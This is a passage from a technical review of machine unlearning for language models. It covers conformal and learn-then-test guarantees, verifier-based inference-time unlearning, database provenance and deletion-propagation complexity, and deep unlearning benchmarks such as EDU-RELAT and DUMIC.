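4. For a new input, form a set of all the labels whose scores are no higher than the threshold.

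If nine calibration photographs have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 0.2, the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.60. The set will therefore include every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.48 for "cat", 0.42 for "fox" and 0.10 for "dog", the set is "cat" and "fox".

The correct label of the new photograph also has a score. If the photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the first eight places 80% of the time. This works even with a bad model, though a bad model produces larger sets.

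For unlearning, Alkhatib and colleagues require that the set usually contain the correct label for data to be retained and usually miss it for data to be forgotten. An earlier paper shows why they don't rely on accuracy. In *Conformal Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025) retrained image classifiers without certain groups of images. Accuracy on those images fell sharply, but sets of roughly 20 labels out of 100 still usually contained the correct one. They concede that their approach doesn't suit requests to forget individual records, where a retrained model remains a suitable reference.

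The general definition in the 2026 paper lets the developer choose any test of an output. The output is "admissible" if its grade reaches a threshold, and unlearning succeeds if:

- on the data to retain, Pr[output is admissible] ≥ 1 − α
- on the data to forget, Pr[output is not admissible] ≥ β

If "admissible" means "correct", α is 0.05 and β is 0.9, the model must answer at least 95% of the retained questions correctly and fail on at least 90% of the forgotten ones. But if "admissible" means "reveals nothing private", the condition on the forgotten data would require leaks, so the developer would have to reverse the test for that data. Giving one fixed reply to every forgotten question isn't a good solution because, as Alkhatib and colleagues point out, it would show an outsider which questions the developer had targeted.

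They suggest certifying such a rate from a limited sample with learn-then-test, a method that Angelopoulos and others developed. The developer tries several settings of the system and treats each as inadequate until the calibration data makes that implausible. Suppose one setting prevents disclosure on 95% of 1,000 calibration questions, and the target is 90%. If the true rate were below 90%, the probability of a result this good would be at most e^(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²), or about 0.7%. A developer who tries five settings and accepts a 5% risk of certifying any bad one can test each at the 1% level, so this setting passes.

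*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to language models, which have no short list of labels to choose from. A second model, the verifier, grades each draft response on how well it avoids the forbidden subject. If the grade is too low, the language model receives the verifier's reasons and tries again. The number of attempts replaces the score. If nine calibration questions needed 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 20 attempts, a limit of seven would produce an acceptable response to at least 80% of new questions, by the same counting as before.

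With a target of 90%, they measured success rates from 80.7% to 96.4% across seven question sets and two model sizes. When no draft passes, their procedure returns the best one so far, which may leak, so a cautious company would have the model refuse to answer instead. The verifier's mistakes also weaken the guarantee. If it misjudges 5% of responses, the guaranteed rate falls from 90% to 85%.

### Deciding which responses reveal a fact

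Kim and colleagues define the goal more strictly. For every query x and every item of knowledge k to be removed, they require:

- Pr[response is in Y(k), given x] ≤ ε

Here Y(k) is the set of responses that reveal k, and ε is a small tolerance. The model should otherwise remain about as capable as before.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what belongs in Y(k). Suppose k is the fact that Ruth is Mia's grandmother. "Mia is Ruth's granddaughter" clearly belongs in the set, as does any other recognisable rewording. "Ruth's son Daniel is Mia's father" also reveals the fact, though it doesn't mention grandparents. If a user asks separately who Daniel's mother is and who Mia's father is, neither answer alone reveals k, so the model could give both and satisfy the definition, even though the user could then work out k. Adding both answers to Y(k) would prevent this, but the model would then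 have to withhold two facts that nobody asked to remove. Nobody can calculate the probability until such cases are settled, so the definition can't help to settle them.

In practice, researchers delegate the decision about whether a response reveals the target knowledge. Kim and colleagues ask another language model, GPT-4o, whether a response contains specific information that can't be inferred from the question alone, and take the majority of five verdicts. They admit that the result depends on how broadly one defines the knowledge. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let users write the verifier's instructions. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) calculate limits on how often a model leaks, and simply assume "a perfect oracle" that can recognise a leak.

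Alkhatib and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers must specify the harm they want to prevent. That seems right, but specifying the harm involves the same policy choice that Yoon and colleagues see in any request to remove knowledge.

### Typical questions and chosen questions

The guarantee of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues is an average over questions, whereas the definition of Kim and colleagues covers each question separately:

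- On average: for a question drawn at random, Pr[response leaks] ≤ α
- In every case: for each possible question, Pr[response leaks] ≤ ε

Suppose 90% of questions never cause a leak and the other 10% always do. The average guarantee holds with α at 0.1, but a user who finds one of the 10% gets the information every time. An average is a sensible measure of accidental disclosure to ordinary customers, but it is nearly useless against someone who chooses questions to extract the target. Learn-then-test doesn't change this, because it makes the developer more confident in the average without extending the guarantee to each question.

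Scholten and colleagues calculate a separate upper limit on the probability of a leak for each question. If a model gives 1,000 independent responses to a question and none leaks, the developer can be 99% confident that the probability of a leak is below about 0.46% per response. But a user can ask the question repeatedly. At 0.46% per response, 500 attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one leak, which is why Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, grade models on the most revealing of k responses.

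Kim and colleagues can't show that their system, CURE, meets their definition, because they can't test every question. CURE drafts a response, looks up the most relevant forbidden items, and uses a small add-on to the model to check the draft and rewrite it if necessary. It revealed the target on 2.25% of direct questions, far less often than the retrained model. On indirect questions, which leave out the author's name, CURE revealed it 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the retrained model. A filter has to catch the original knowledge each time it appears, whereas a retrained model can only guess, however someone phrases the question.

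Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried nine kinds of adversarial question, including role play and questions in other languages. With the same limit of 12 attempts for each kind, the success rate fell slightly in three of the nine. This is encouraging, but the questions came from a fixed collection, and a real attacker would adapt to the system. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate probing can break the assumption behind their guarantees and point to statistical corrections for cases where new questions differ from the calibration set. Such corrections usually require some knowledge of how the questions differ, and an attacker has no reason to provide it.

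### Hosted models and released weights

Non-disclosure is often enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because customers see only the responses. The company can limit repeated questions and update the verifier's instructions as soon as a request arrives. It doesn't need the original training data, which it may no longer have. The delay can also be small. In one test by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, the average response took 1.38 seconds instead of 1.12 when 1% of questions concerned forgotten subjects.

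A guarantee about a model's outputs may be enough for someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out her address, but it may not be if she objects that the company had no right to use her data. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that such guarantees may not satisfy privacy law by themselves, and they recommend separate work on preventing people from reconstructing training data from the weights.

When a developer publishes the weights, however, users can run the model without the protection of CURE or the verifier system, because both leave the original weights unchanged. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say their method cannot stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting information. Alkhatib and colleagues' definition also allows methods that change the weights, so a developer could certify a model changed this way before release. But the certificate would cover only the released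 version, on questions like those in the calibration set. Users can ask other questions, generate as many responses as they like, or train the model further, and further training has restored suppressed knowledge in several experiments.

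## How databases trace a derived fact to its sources

Deep unlearning, the third view, depends on knowing every way to derive a fact. Database researchers have worked on that problem since the late 1990s, for reasons unrelated to language models. For example, a company might send its database a query, a request for all the rows that meet certain conditions. If one of the answers looks wrong, someone may want to know which stored rows produced it.

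*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main approaches using the example of a small travel website that stores one table of agencies and one of tours.

| Row | Agency | Home city | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | BayTours | San Francisco | 415-1200 |
| t2 | HarborCruz | Santa Cruz | 831-3000 |

| Row | Type of tour | Agency | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| t3 | cable car | BayTours | San Francisco |
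| t4 | bus | BayTours | Santa Cruz |
| t5 | boat | BayTours | Santa Cruz |
| t6 | boat | BayTours | Monterey |
| t7 | boat | HarborCruz | Monterey |
| t8 | train | HarborCruz | Carmel |

### Lineage and witnesses

Suppose a customer asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. The query matches each agency with its own tours and keeps only the boat tours. It returns two answers, (BayTours, 415-1200) and (HarborCruz, 831-3000).

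The lineage of an answer is the set of stored rows that contributed to it. (Cao and Yang used the word more broadly, for everything a system computes from a record.) The lineage of the HarborCruz answer is {t2, t7}, the agency's own entry and its one boat tour. BayTours has two boat tours, so the lineage of its answer is {t1, t5, t6}.

Lineage is not detailed enough to predict what a deletion will do. The BayTours answer needs t1 and either of the two tours, but its lineage would be the same if it needed all three rows. Glavic (2021), in *Data Provenance*, gives a similar example. A query for the names of students and teachers who drink more than one cup of coffee a day returns "Peter", the name of both a student and a teacher who drink that much. The lineage contains both rows, but deleting only one leaves the name in the result.

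A witness is a set of stored rows that is enough for the query to return the answer. For BayTours, {t1, t5} and {t1, t6} are both witnesses. Adding rows to a witness, even irrelevant ones, always gives another witness, so 96 of the 256 subsets of the eight rows are witnesses. A witness is minimal if no smaller part of it is enough, and only {t1, t5} and {t1, t6} are minimal.

Why-provenance is a more selective collection of witnesses. To find it, one follows the query step by step and records the rows used in each way of producing the answer. For the BayTours boat tours, this gives exactly the two minimal witnesses, but in other cases it can include larger ones. Suppose a second query lists every city where an agency offers tours, along with the agency's phone number, and assumes that agencies always offer tours in their home city. It returns (San Francisco, 415-1200) both because t1 gives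 San Francisco as BayTours's home city and because t3 lists a BayTours cable car tour there, for which the query looks up the phone number in t1. The why-provenance therefore consists of {t1} and {t1, t3}, of which only {t1} is minimal.

Where-provenance identifies the table cell from which a query copied a value. In the HarborCruz answer, the query copied the phone number from t2. This helps someone trace a misprinted number, but it is a poor guide to deletion, because deleting t7 would remove the whole HarborCruz answer even though the phone number did not come from t7.

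### Derivations as polynomials

How-provenance, which Green and others introduced, also shows how the rows combine. Each stored row becomes a variable. Multiplication means that a derivation uses rows together, and addition means that there are alternative derivations. The BayTours boat answer becomes:

- t1·t5 + t1·t6 = t1·(t5 + t6)

The answer (San Francisco, 415-1200) is annotated with t1² + t1·t3. t1 is squared because one derivation uses it twice, once for the home city and once for the phone number.

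Deleting a row is represented by replacing its variable with 0. Without t5, the BayTours polynomial becomes t1·0 + t1·t6 = t1·t6, so the answer remains. Without t1, both terms are 0 and the answer disappears.

These calculations need surprisingly little algebra. A commutative semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey the familiar laws:

- The order and grouping of terms make no difference to either operation.
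- x + 0 = x, x·1 = x and x·0 = 0.
- x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z.

A semiring need not have subtraction or division. The provenance semiring consists of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the row variables. The polynomial 0 marks an absent fact, and 1 marks a fact that holds without any stored row.

One polynomial can be used to answer several questions. Replacing every variable in t1·t5 + t1·t6 with 1 gives 2, the number of derivations. Replacing each variable with "true" if its row remains or "false" if it was deleted, and reading addition as "or" and multiplication as "and", shows whether the answer is still in the result. Ignoring powers and coefficients gives the why-provenance, and then dropping any term that contains all the rows of another gives the minimal witnesses. Cheney and colleagues prove that this works for a broad class of queries. The polynomial can't be recovered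 from the minimal witnesses, since {t1} could have come from t1 or from t1² + t1·t3. They also show that where-provenance doesn't fit into a semiring, because a semiring attaches one label to a whole row, so it can't track individual cells.

The polynomial also shows when derivations share a row. The answer (Santa Cruz, 415-1200) has the polynomial t1·(t4 + t5), so both of its derivations use t1. Suppose t1, t4 and t5 are independently correct with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. At least one of the two tours, t4 or t5, is correct with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the answer has support with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Treating the two derivations as independent would give 0.623, which is too high because both fail if t1 is wrong.

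Some systems store provenance as they compute each answer. Orchestra, a system for sharing data between organisations, keeps it alongside the rows that each organisation derives from the others' data. When one organisation deletes a row, the others can find and delete any derived rows that have no remaining derivation. The alternative is to reconstruct provenance on request, which saves storage but works only while the source tables are still available.

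### A family with four derivations

The same algebra works for facts and rules. Take six stored facts about a family:

- t0: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- a: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- b: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- c: Camila's child is Quinn.
- d: Wyatt's brother is Quinn.
- e: Quinn's father is Xavier.

There are two rules, which ignore stepchildren and half-brothers:

- If a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child.
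- If someone's brother is a woman's child, that person is her child too.

The target fact is t0, "Camila's child is Wyatt". The list already contains it, which gives the term t0. The first rule also derives it from a and b, because Camila's husband is Wyatt's father. The second rule derives it from c and d, because Wyatt's brother is Camila's child.

The fourth derivation takes two steps. The first rule derives "Camila's child is Quinn" from a and e, so that fact would hold even without c, and its polynomial is c + ae. The second rule then combines it with d. Altogether, the target has the polynomial:

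- t0 + ab + (c + ae)d = t0 + ab + cd + aed

Deleting t0 alone leaves three derivations. A cut has to turn every term into 0, so it must include at least one fact from each of {t0}, {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, e, d}.

Every cut contains t0. If it also contains a, then ab and aed are both gone, and deleting either c or d deals with cd. If it spares a, it has to contain b. Deleting d then breaks both remaining derivations. If it spares d as well, it needs both c and e, one for each of them. That gives four minimal cuts, from which nobody could restore a single fact without also restoring the target:

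| Minimal cut | Stored facts that remain | Does "Camila's child is Quinn" still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| {t0, a, c} | b, d, e | No |
| {t0, a, d} | b, c, e | Yes |
| {t0, b, d} | a, c, e | Yes |
| {t0, b, c, e} | a, d | No |

The cut {t0, a, c} deletes every fact that mentions Camila, and {t0, b, d} deletes every fact that mentions Wyatt. The largest cut keeps Camila's marriage and the fact that Wyatt and Quinn are brothers, but deletes every fact about who their parents are.

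The theory gives no reason to prefer one of these cuts over another. Deleting as few stored facts as possible rules out only the last. Keeping "Camila's child is Quinn" as well still leaves a choice between {t0, a, d} and {t0, b, d}, which depends on whether it matters more to keep the fact about Camila's husband or the one about Wyatt's father.

*Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) describes a score for how much an answer depends on each fact in Datalog, a language for writing rules like the two above, but the score doesn't help much here. Called responsibility, it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts one must delete so that the target still holds but would fail without the fact in question. For t0, k is 2, because deleting a and c leaves t0 as the only support. So t0 scores 1/3, as do a, b, c and d. Only e scores lower, at 1/4, because it takes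 part in a single derivation that needs two other facts.

Requiring some facts to stay leaves fewer cuts to choose from. If Camila's marriage has to stay, the only cuts left are {t0, b, d} and {t0, b, c, e}. If Wyatt's father has to stay too, no cut is possible, because a and b are enough to derive the target.

### Rules that apply to their own results

The second family rule uses one fact about a woman's children to derive another, so it can apply to its own results. This is called recursion. It caused no trouble above because the list gave the brothers in one direction only. Suppose someone adds the fact f, "Quinn's brother is Wyatt". If T is the polynomial of the target and Q that of "Camila's child is Quinn", then:

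- T = t0 + ab + dQ
- Q = c + ae + fT

Each now depends on the other. Putting the second equation into the first gives T = P + dfT, where P is the old polynomial t0 + ab + cd + aed. Replacing the T on the right again and again produces an endless sum:

- T = P + dfP + (df)²P + (df)³P + …

Each extra term is a circular derivation, which concludes that Wyatt is Camila's child, infers from this that Quinn is too, and then uses Quinn to infer the same of Wyatt again. Cheney and colleagues give an example in which the coefficients also grow. They add a rule that joins two trips into a longer one if the first ends where the second starts. The cable car tour starts and ends in San Francisco, so it can be joined to itself any number of times, and its polynomial begins t1·t3 + t1²·t3² + 2·t1³·t3³ + 5·t1⁴·t3⁴. The third term has a coefficient of 2 because a tour of three rides can be made by joining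 the first two to the third, or the first to the last two.

Circular derivations do not affect a cut. Every term in dfP contains all the facts of some term in P, so deleting enough facts to break every term in P also breaks every term in dfP. Researchers often build this into the algebra by using an absorptive semiring, in which x + xy = x. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) explains that the infinite sum always has a finite value in such a semiring. A circuit, which computes each intermediate result once and reuses it, can represent that value in a size that grows only polynomially with the data.

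Even without circular derivations, recursion can produce an enormous number of minimal witnesses. In a query without recursion, a minimal witness can contain no more rows than the query has conditions, but recursion removes this limit. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* considers a network of one-way links that lead from a start, through a series of layers with two stops each, to a finish. Each stop links to both stops in the next layer. The target fact is that some route leads from the start to the finish, and each route is a minimal witness. With 20 layers, there are only 80 links but 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal witnesses.

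Yet deleting the two links that leave the start breaks them all. For facts about routes, the smallest cut is the network's minimum cut, which fast algorithms can find without listing the routes. So a long list of derivations doesn't necessarily make removal difficult. Listing them still takes a lot of computation. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2026) notes that until 2020 only a couple of projects had considered implementing why-provenance for recursive queries, although the theory was decades old.

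### Deleting a row from a view

Databases often present the result of a query as if it were a table, called a view. To delete a row from a view, the system has to decide which stored rows to delete. In *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024) date this problem to at least 1982. Researchers usually try to minimise either the source side effect, which is the number of stored rows deleted, or the view side effect, which is the number of other rows that disappear from the view.

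In the travel website example, changing as little stored data as possible can conflict with preserving the rest of the list. Suppose the site's operators want to remove (Santa Cruz, 415-1200) from the list of cities and phone numbers. The polynomial is t1·(t4 + t5), so deleting t1 is enough, but this also removes BayTours's entries for San Francisco and Monterey. Deleting t4 and t5 instead removes one more stored row but leaves the rest of the list intact.

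Sometimes every way of removing a derived fact also removes others that should stay. In an example from *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016), users can open a file if they belong to a group that has access to it. Tom can open the file f3 only through the group g3. Taking Tom out of g3 also stops him from opening f1, and ending the group's access to f3 also stops John from opening it. The administrator has to accept one of these losses or leave Tom's access to f3 in place.

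Whatever the deletion is meant to minimize, the deleted rows must include at least one row from every minimal witness. A set of rows that does this is called a hitting set. Finding the smallest hitting set for an arbitrary collection of sets is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input, and finding one would prove P = NP. But a query's structure constrains its witnesses, and some structures make the problem easy.

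### Which queries are hard

As Cheney and colleagues describe, Buneman, Khanna and Tan found the first general boundary between easy and hard classes of queries. They considered queries built from selection (keeping rows that meet a condition), projection (dropping columns), join (matching rows from different tables) and union (merging results). By both measures, the problem is NP-hard for the class of queries that combine joins with projection or union, and easy for the remaining classes.

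The reason is visible in the polynomials. If a query only selects and joins, each answer has a single term, such as t1·t5, and deleting any one of its rows removes the answer. If a query has no joins, each term is a single row, as in t4 + t5, and all of the rows must be deleted. The choice is difficult only when an answer has several terms with several rows in each, as in Camila's family.

This boundary is rather coarse, because most useful queries combine joins with projection and many of them are easy in practice. Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) drew a finer boundary for the source side effect in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*. They kept the query fixed while the data grew, and considered queries that join tables without using any table twice.

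Suppose a database has separate tables of flights, trains and ferries. A query checks whether any journey takes a flight from x to y, then a train from y to z, then a ferry from z to anywhere. Finding the fewest connections to delete so that no such journey remains is easy, because it is another minimum-cut problem. If the ferry has to return to x, the problem becomes NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

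The round trip is hard because its three tables form what Freire and colleagues call a triad, meaning that any two of them are linked by shared variables that don't occur in the third. For example, flights and trains share y, which is not in the ferry table. The one-way journey has no triad, because flights and ferries are linked only through y and z, which are both in the train table. Freire and colleagues prove that, once we set aside tables from which a smallest deletion never needs a row, a query of this type is NP-complete if it contains a triad and easy if it doesn't.

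The boundary is different for the view side effect, where Kimelfeld and others proved that it depends on whether the query is "head-dominated". Tables belong to the same group if they are linked by variables missing from the answer. A query is head-dominated if every group has a single table containing all the variables that the group contributes to the answer. If the one-way query lists the first and last stop of each journey, it is not head-dominated, because flights contain the first stop and ferries the last, but no table contains both. Deleting a pair of stops from the list is therefore NP-complete if the goal is to lose the fewest other pairs, although it is easy if the goal is to delete the fewest stored rows.

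Much less is known about queries that use a table more than once, as the grandparent rule does with "parent of". Researchers conjecture that each such query is also either easy or NP-complete. *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (Bodirsky and Semanišinová, 2026) proves this for queries over a single two-column table that may contain duplicate rows. The general conjecture is still open.

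Deciding whether a given fact belongs to any minimal witness is easy without recursion, but *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (Salimi and Bertossi, 2015) showed that it is NP-complete for recursive rules. Someone with a large set of recursive rules may therefore struggle to find out which facts are relevant to a removal.

All these results concern the worst case, and real data is often kinder. Makhija and Gatterbauer turn the problem into an integer linear programme, a standard form for which companies sell highly optimised software. For Camila's family, each variable is 1 if its fact goes and 0 if it stays. The task is to minimise t0 + a + b + c + d + e subject to:

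- t0 ≥ 1
- a + b ≥ 1
- c + d ≥ 1
- a + d + e ≥ 1

Three of the four minimal cuts have the smallest total, 3. Weights can break the tie. If losing Camila's marriage is twice as bad as losing any other fact, the first term after t0 in the sum to minimise becomes 2a, and {t0, b, d} is the only cut with a total of 3. The software finds this cut immediately, but a person has to choose the weight.

Makhija and Gatterbauer extend this to every version of the problem that they know of, including ones that protect rows in several views at once. They prove that their programme runs in polynomial time in all the cases already known to be easy, even when the software isn't told that a case is easy. The exact form of the constraints greatly affects the running time. In one experiment, a more obvious set of constraints took over three hours, while theirs took under 20 seconds.

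When an exact solution is impractical, an approximate one may be enough. Panigrahi, Patwa and Roy (2019), in *Generalized Deletion Propagation on Counting Conjunctive Query Answers*, study how to remove at least a given number of answers, rather than a particular one, from the results of queries that join tables without dropping columns. Their method deletes at most p times as many rows as necessary, where p is the number of tables. For a query over three tables, it could delete 30 rows when 10 would have been enough.

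### Rewriting the query and adding a rule

Database software routinely rewrites queries to make them faster, which creates a problem for most forms of provenance. Cheney and colleagues illustrate it with a table of three pairs, (1, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 2), labelled t, t′ and t″. One query returns every pair (x, y) in the table. Another returns every pair (x, y) for which the table also contains some pair (x, z). The extra condition is always true, since z can equal y, so the two queries give the same answers on any table. Yet the answer (1, 2) has different provenance under each:

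| Account of the answer (1, 2) | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {t} | {t, t′} |
| Why-provenance | {t} | {t} and {t, t′} |
| How-provenance | t | t² + t·t′ |
| Where-provenance of the value 1 | t | t and t′ |
| Minimal witnesses | {t} | {t} |

Equivalent queries return the same answers from any set of rows. Whether a set is a witness depends on what the query returns from it, so equivalent queries have the same witnesses and therefore the same minimal witnesses. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* proves the corresponding result for recursive rules. A cut only has to break the minimal witnesses, so the choice of cuts doesn't depend on how the rules are written.

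It does depend on what the rules imply. Suppose someone adds a rule to Camila's family that two boys with the same father are brothers, and Wyatt and Quinn are both boys. They have the same father, so facts b and e now imply d, that they are brothers. Quinn is Camila's child (c), so by the old second rule Wyatt is too. This makes {b, c, e} a new minimal witness for the target. The cut {t0, a, d} used to work, but it leaves all three of these facts in place, so anyone who had chosen it would now have to delete b, c or e as well.

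## The view that the target is every derivation of a fact

The third view is the closest that research on language models has come to using derivation provenance. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can lose a fact and still hold everything needed to work it out. The example of Camila, Xavier and Wyatt comes from their paper. They want to remove enough of the supporting facts that the target no longer follows, which amounts to finding a cut. They take the idea of deductive closure partly from the survey of database provenance by Cheney and colleagues.

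### Minimal deep unlearning sets

Let K be the facts that the model held before unlearning, R a set of rules, and U the facts that an unlearning method removed. Write Ω(K∖U, R) for the deductive closure of the facts that remain. The method has deeply unlearned the target fact k if:

- k is not in Ω(K∖U, R)

If the model has lost k itself but k still follows from the rest, Wu and colleagues call the result superficial unlearning.

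Removing every fact would satisfy this definition, so they add a second one. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal stops k from following, while removing any smaller part of it does not. Each notion has a counterpart in database theory:

| Deep unlearning | Databases |
|---|---|
| Facts that the model holds | Stored rows |
| Rules | Query, or recursive rules |
| Target fact | Answer to delete |
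| Minimal deep unlearning set | Minimal cut |
| Facts lost outside that set | Unnecessary deletions |

Database researchers usually want the smallest cut, a problem that *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) calls resilience. Wu and colleagues require only that a set contain no unnecessary facts, so all four minimal cuts for Camila's family qualify, including the one with four facts.

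Logicians who study how to give up a belief consistently have arrived at the same construction. *Revising Ontologies via Models* (2021) describes kernel contraction, which finds every minimal set of statements that implies the unwanted statement, then removes at least one statement from each. A separate "incision function" selects the statements to remove, so, as in database theory, the logic alone does not determine the choice.

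Finding the best set for a given comparison can be NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues generate a variety of minimal sets at random:

1. Start a removal set with the target in it.
2. Find every application of a rule that yields the target. If an application uses no fact already in the set, add one of its premises at random.
3. Do the same for each fact just added, because the rules might otherwise derive it again.
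4. Go through the set in random order and put back any fact whose return would not restore the target.

In Camila's family, the first two steps might add "Wyatt's father is Xavier" to break one derivation and "Camila's child is Quinn" to break another. But the fact about Quinn also follows from Camila's marriage and Quinn's father, so the third step might add the marriage. With the marriage gone, the fact about Wyatt's father no longer helps to infer the target, so the last step puts it back. The result is one of the three-fact minimal cuts. Repeating the procedure with different random choices gives other cuts.

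### Recall and accuracy

Real unlearning methods rarely remove exactly one of these sets. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the removed facts U with whichever minimal set U* they cover best, and calculate two scores:

- recall = the share of U* that the method removed
- accuracy = the share of the facts outside U* that the model still holds

Suppose a method removes three of the six facts about Camila's family: the target, Camila's marriage and "Quinn's father is Xavier". The best-matching cut contains the target, the marriage and "Camila's child is Quinn". The method removed two of those three facts, so its recall is 2/3. It also removed one of the three facts outside the cut, so its accuracy is also 2/3. It removed three facts, as many as the smallest cuts contain, but the target still follows from the facts that Quinn is Camila's child and Wyatt's brother.

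In fact, the target still follows whenever the recall is below 1. If the removed facts broke every derivation, they would include some minimal set in full, and the recall would be 1. A method that removes eight of the ten facts in its closest minimal set has a recall of 0.8, and at least one complete derivation survives. Recall is a reasonable measure of progress, but someone who wants the target fact needs only that one derivation. (The random procedure may miss some minimal sets, so a measured recall can fall short of 1 even when the removal has succeeded.)

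### An invented family

Wu and colleagues tried to test these ideas on real facts, but found the available collections too incomplete. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B without listing B as a neighbour of A. It was also hard to word questions so that a model's failure to answer showed that it didn't know the fact. They therefore created EDU-RELAT, a dataset about an invented family of 100 people over four generations. It contains 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules about relationships.

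They trained four language models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters on these facts. They chose 55 target facts, five for each of 11 kinds of relationship, and tried to remove them one at a time with four methods. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, task vector and Who's Harry Potter. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it has overlearned the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy, but lowers the original model's probability of producing the words that became more likely in the copy.

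Each method has a setting that controls how aggressively it removes information. The table gives the average accuracy when the setting was strong enough to reach a recall of at least 0.8:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
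| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. The best was gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, with an accuracy of 0.77, which means that removing one fact also removed roughly 160 others. When Wu and colleagues instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, the same method and model had an average recall of 0.75. That average doesn't show how many of the 55 targets had become impossible to derive.

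Removing only the target fact was much easier, and gradient ascent did so with little loss of accuracy. Removing its derivations as well mostly damaged knowledge of family relationships. On the two Llama models, at a recall of 0.8, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Three of the methods also did better on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models better capture how facts are connected, so that removing one fact affects the right related facts.

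The experiment was a hard test because the methods trained only on the target. The training data did not identify which supporting facts to remove, and a single target could require removing more than ten. Success would have been surprising, since it required that forgetting the target happen to spread to enough supporting facts to block every derivation, and not much further.

### Finding the cut first

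Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, first choose the supporting facts and add them to the forget set. Developers can combine their system, DUMIC ("deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts"), with ordinary unlearning methods. Suppose a model has to forget that the Harry Potter characters Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. If it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, anyone can infer the target.

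A complete list of facts and rules was available for EDU-RELAT. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model, so DUMIC queries the model itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) had already used this approach to evaluate unlearning.

The search starts with Ron, the subject of the target. DUMIC asks the model for facts about Ron, collects the names in the response, and asks how each of these people or things is related to him. It then repeats the process for each new name. When a chain of relationships reaches Ginny within a set number of steps, DUMIC records the chain as a candidate path.

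The model's response may leave out somebody important. To find more names, Wang and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the model's intermediate layers into words, including words that do not appear in the response. DUMIC queries the model about these names too.

Many candidate paths don't imply the target. For example, Ron is Harry's friend and Harry is Ginny's husband, but these facts don't imply that Ron and Ginny are siblings. A second language model therefore checks whether the facts on each path imply the target without outside knowledge. DUMIC also turns each fact into a multiple-choice question with an "Unknown" option and keeps the fact only if the original model answers correctly and with enough confidence.

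It is worth checking whether a model knows a fact before training it to forget that fact. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that training a model to forget information it never memorised erases nothing and severely damages its general abilities.

Finally, DUMIC combines the remaining paths into one graph and selects the cut with the lowest total weight. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, corrected for overconfidence. Suppose one path uses facts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and another uses the same 0.9 fact with one at 0.7. The shared fact has a weight of 0.9 and the other two total 1.3, so DUMIC removes the shared fact.

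A model's confidence in a fact is a crude stand-in for the fact's value. A model can assign high confidence to a trivial fact and low confidence to a useful one, in which case DUMIC will tend to delete the useful one. But the same calculation works with any other weights, so a developer who knows which facts matter could supply better ones.

### Results on two larger models

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. To check the search, they built a reference graph of 4,122 relationships extracted from the seven Harry Potter novels. Of the facts each model had learned, they chose as targets the 100 with the most supporting paths in this graph.

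They compared three forget sets. The first contained only the 100 targets. The second contained the targets and every supporting fact the search found, for a total of 616 facts on Qwen and 639 on Gemma. The third contained the targets and only the supporting facts in the cuts, for a total of 236 on Qwen and 232 on Gemma.

The path score in the table below is 1 if every path in the reference graph is broken, and 0 if the model's confidence in the paths hasn't changed. The neighbour score is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. These results are for gradient ascent, one of five unlearning methods in the study:

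| Model | Forget set | Path score | Neighbour score | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
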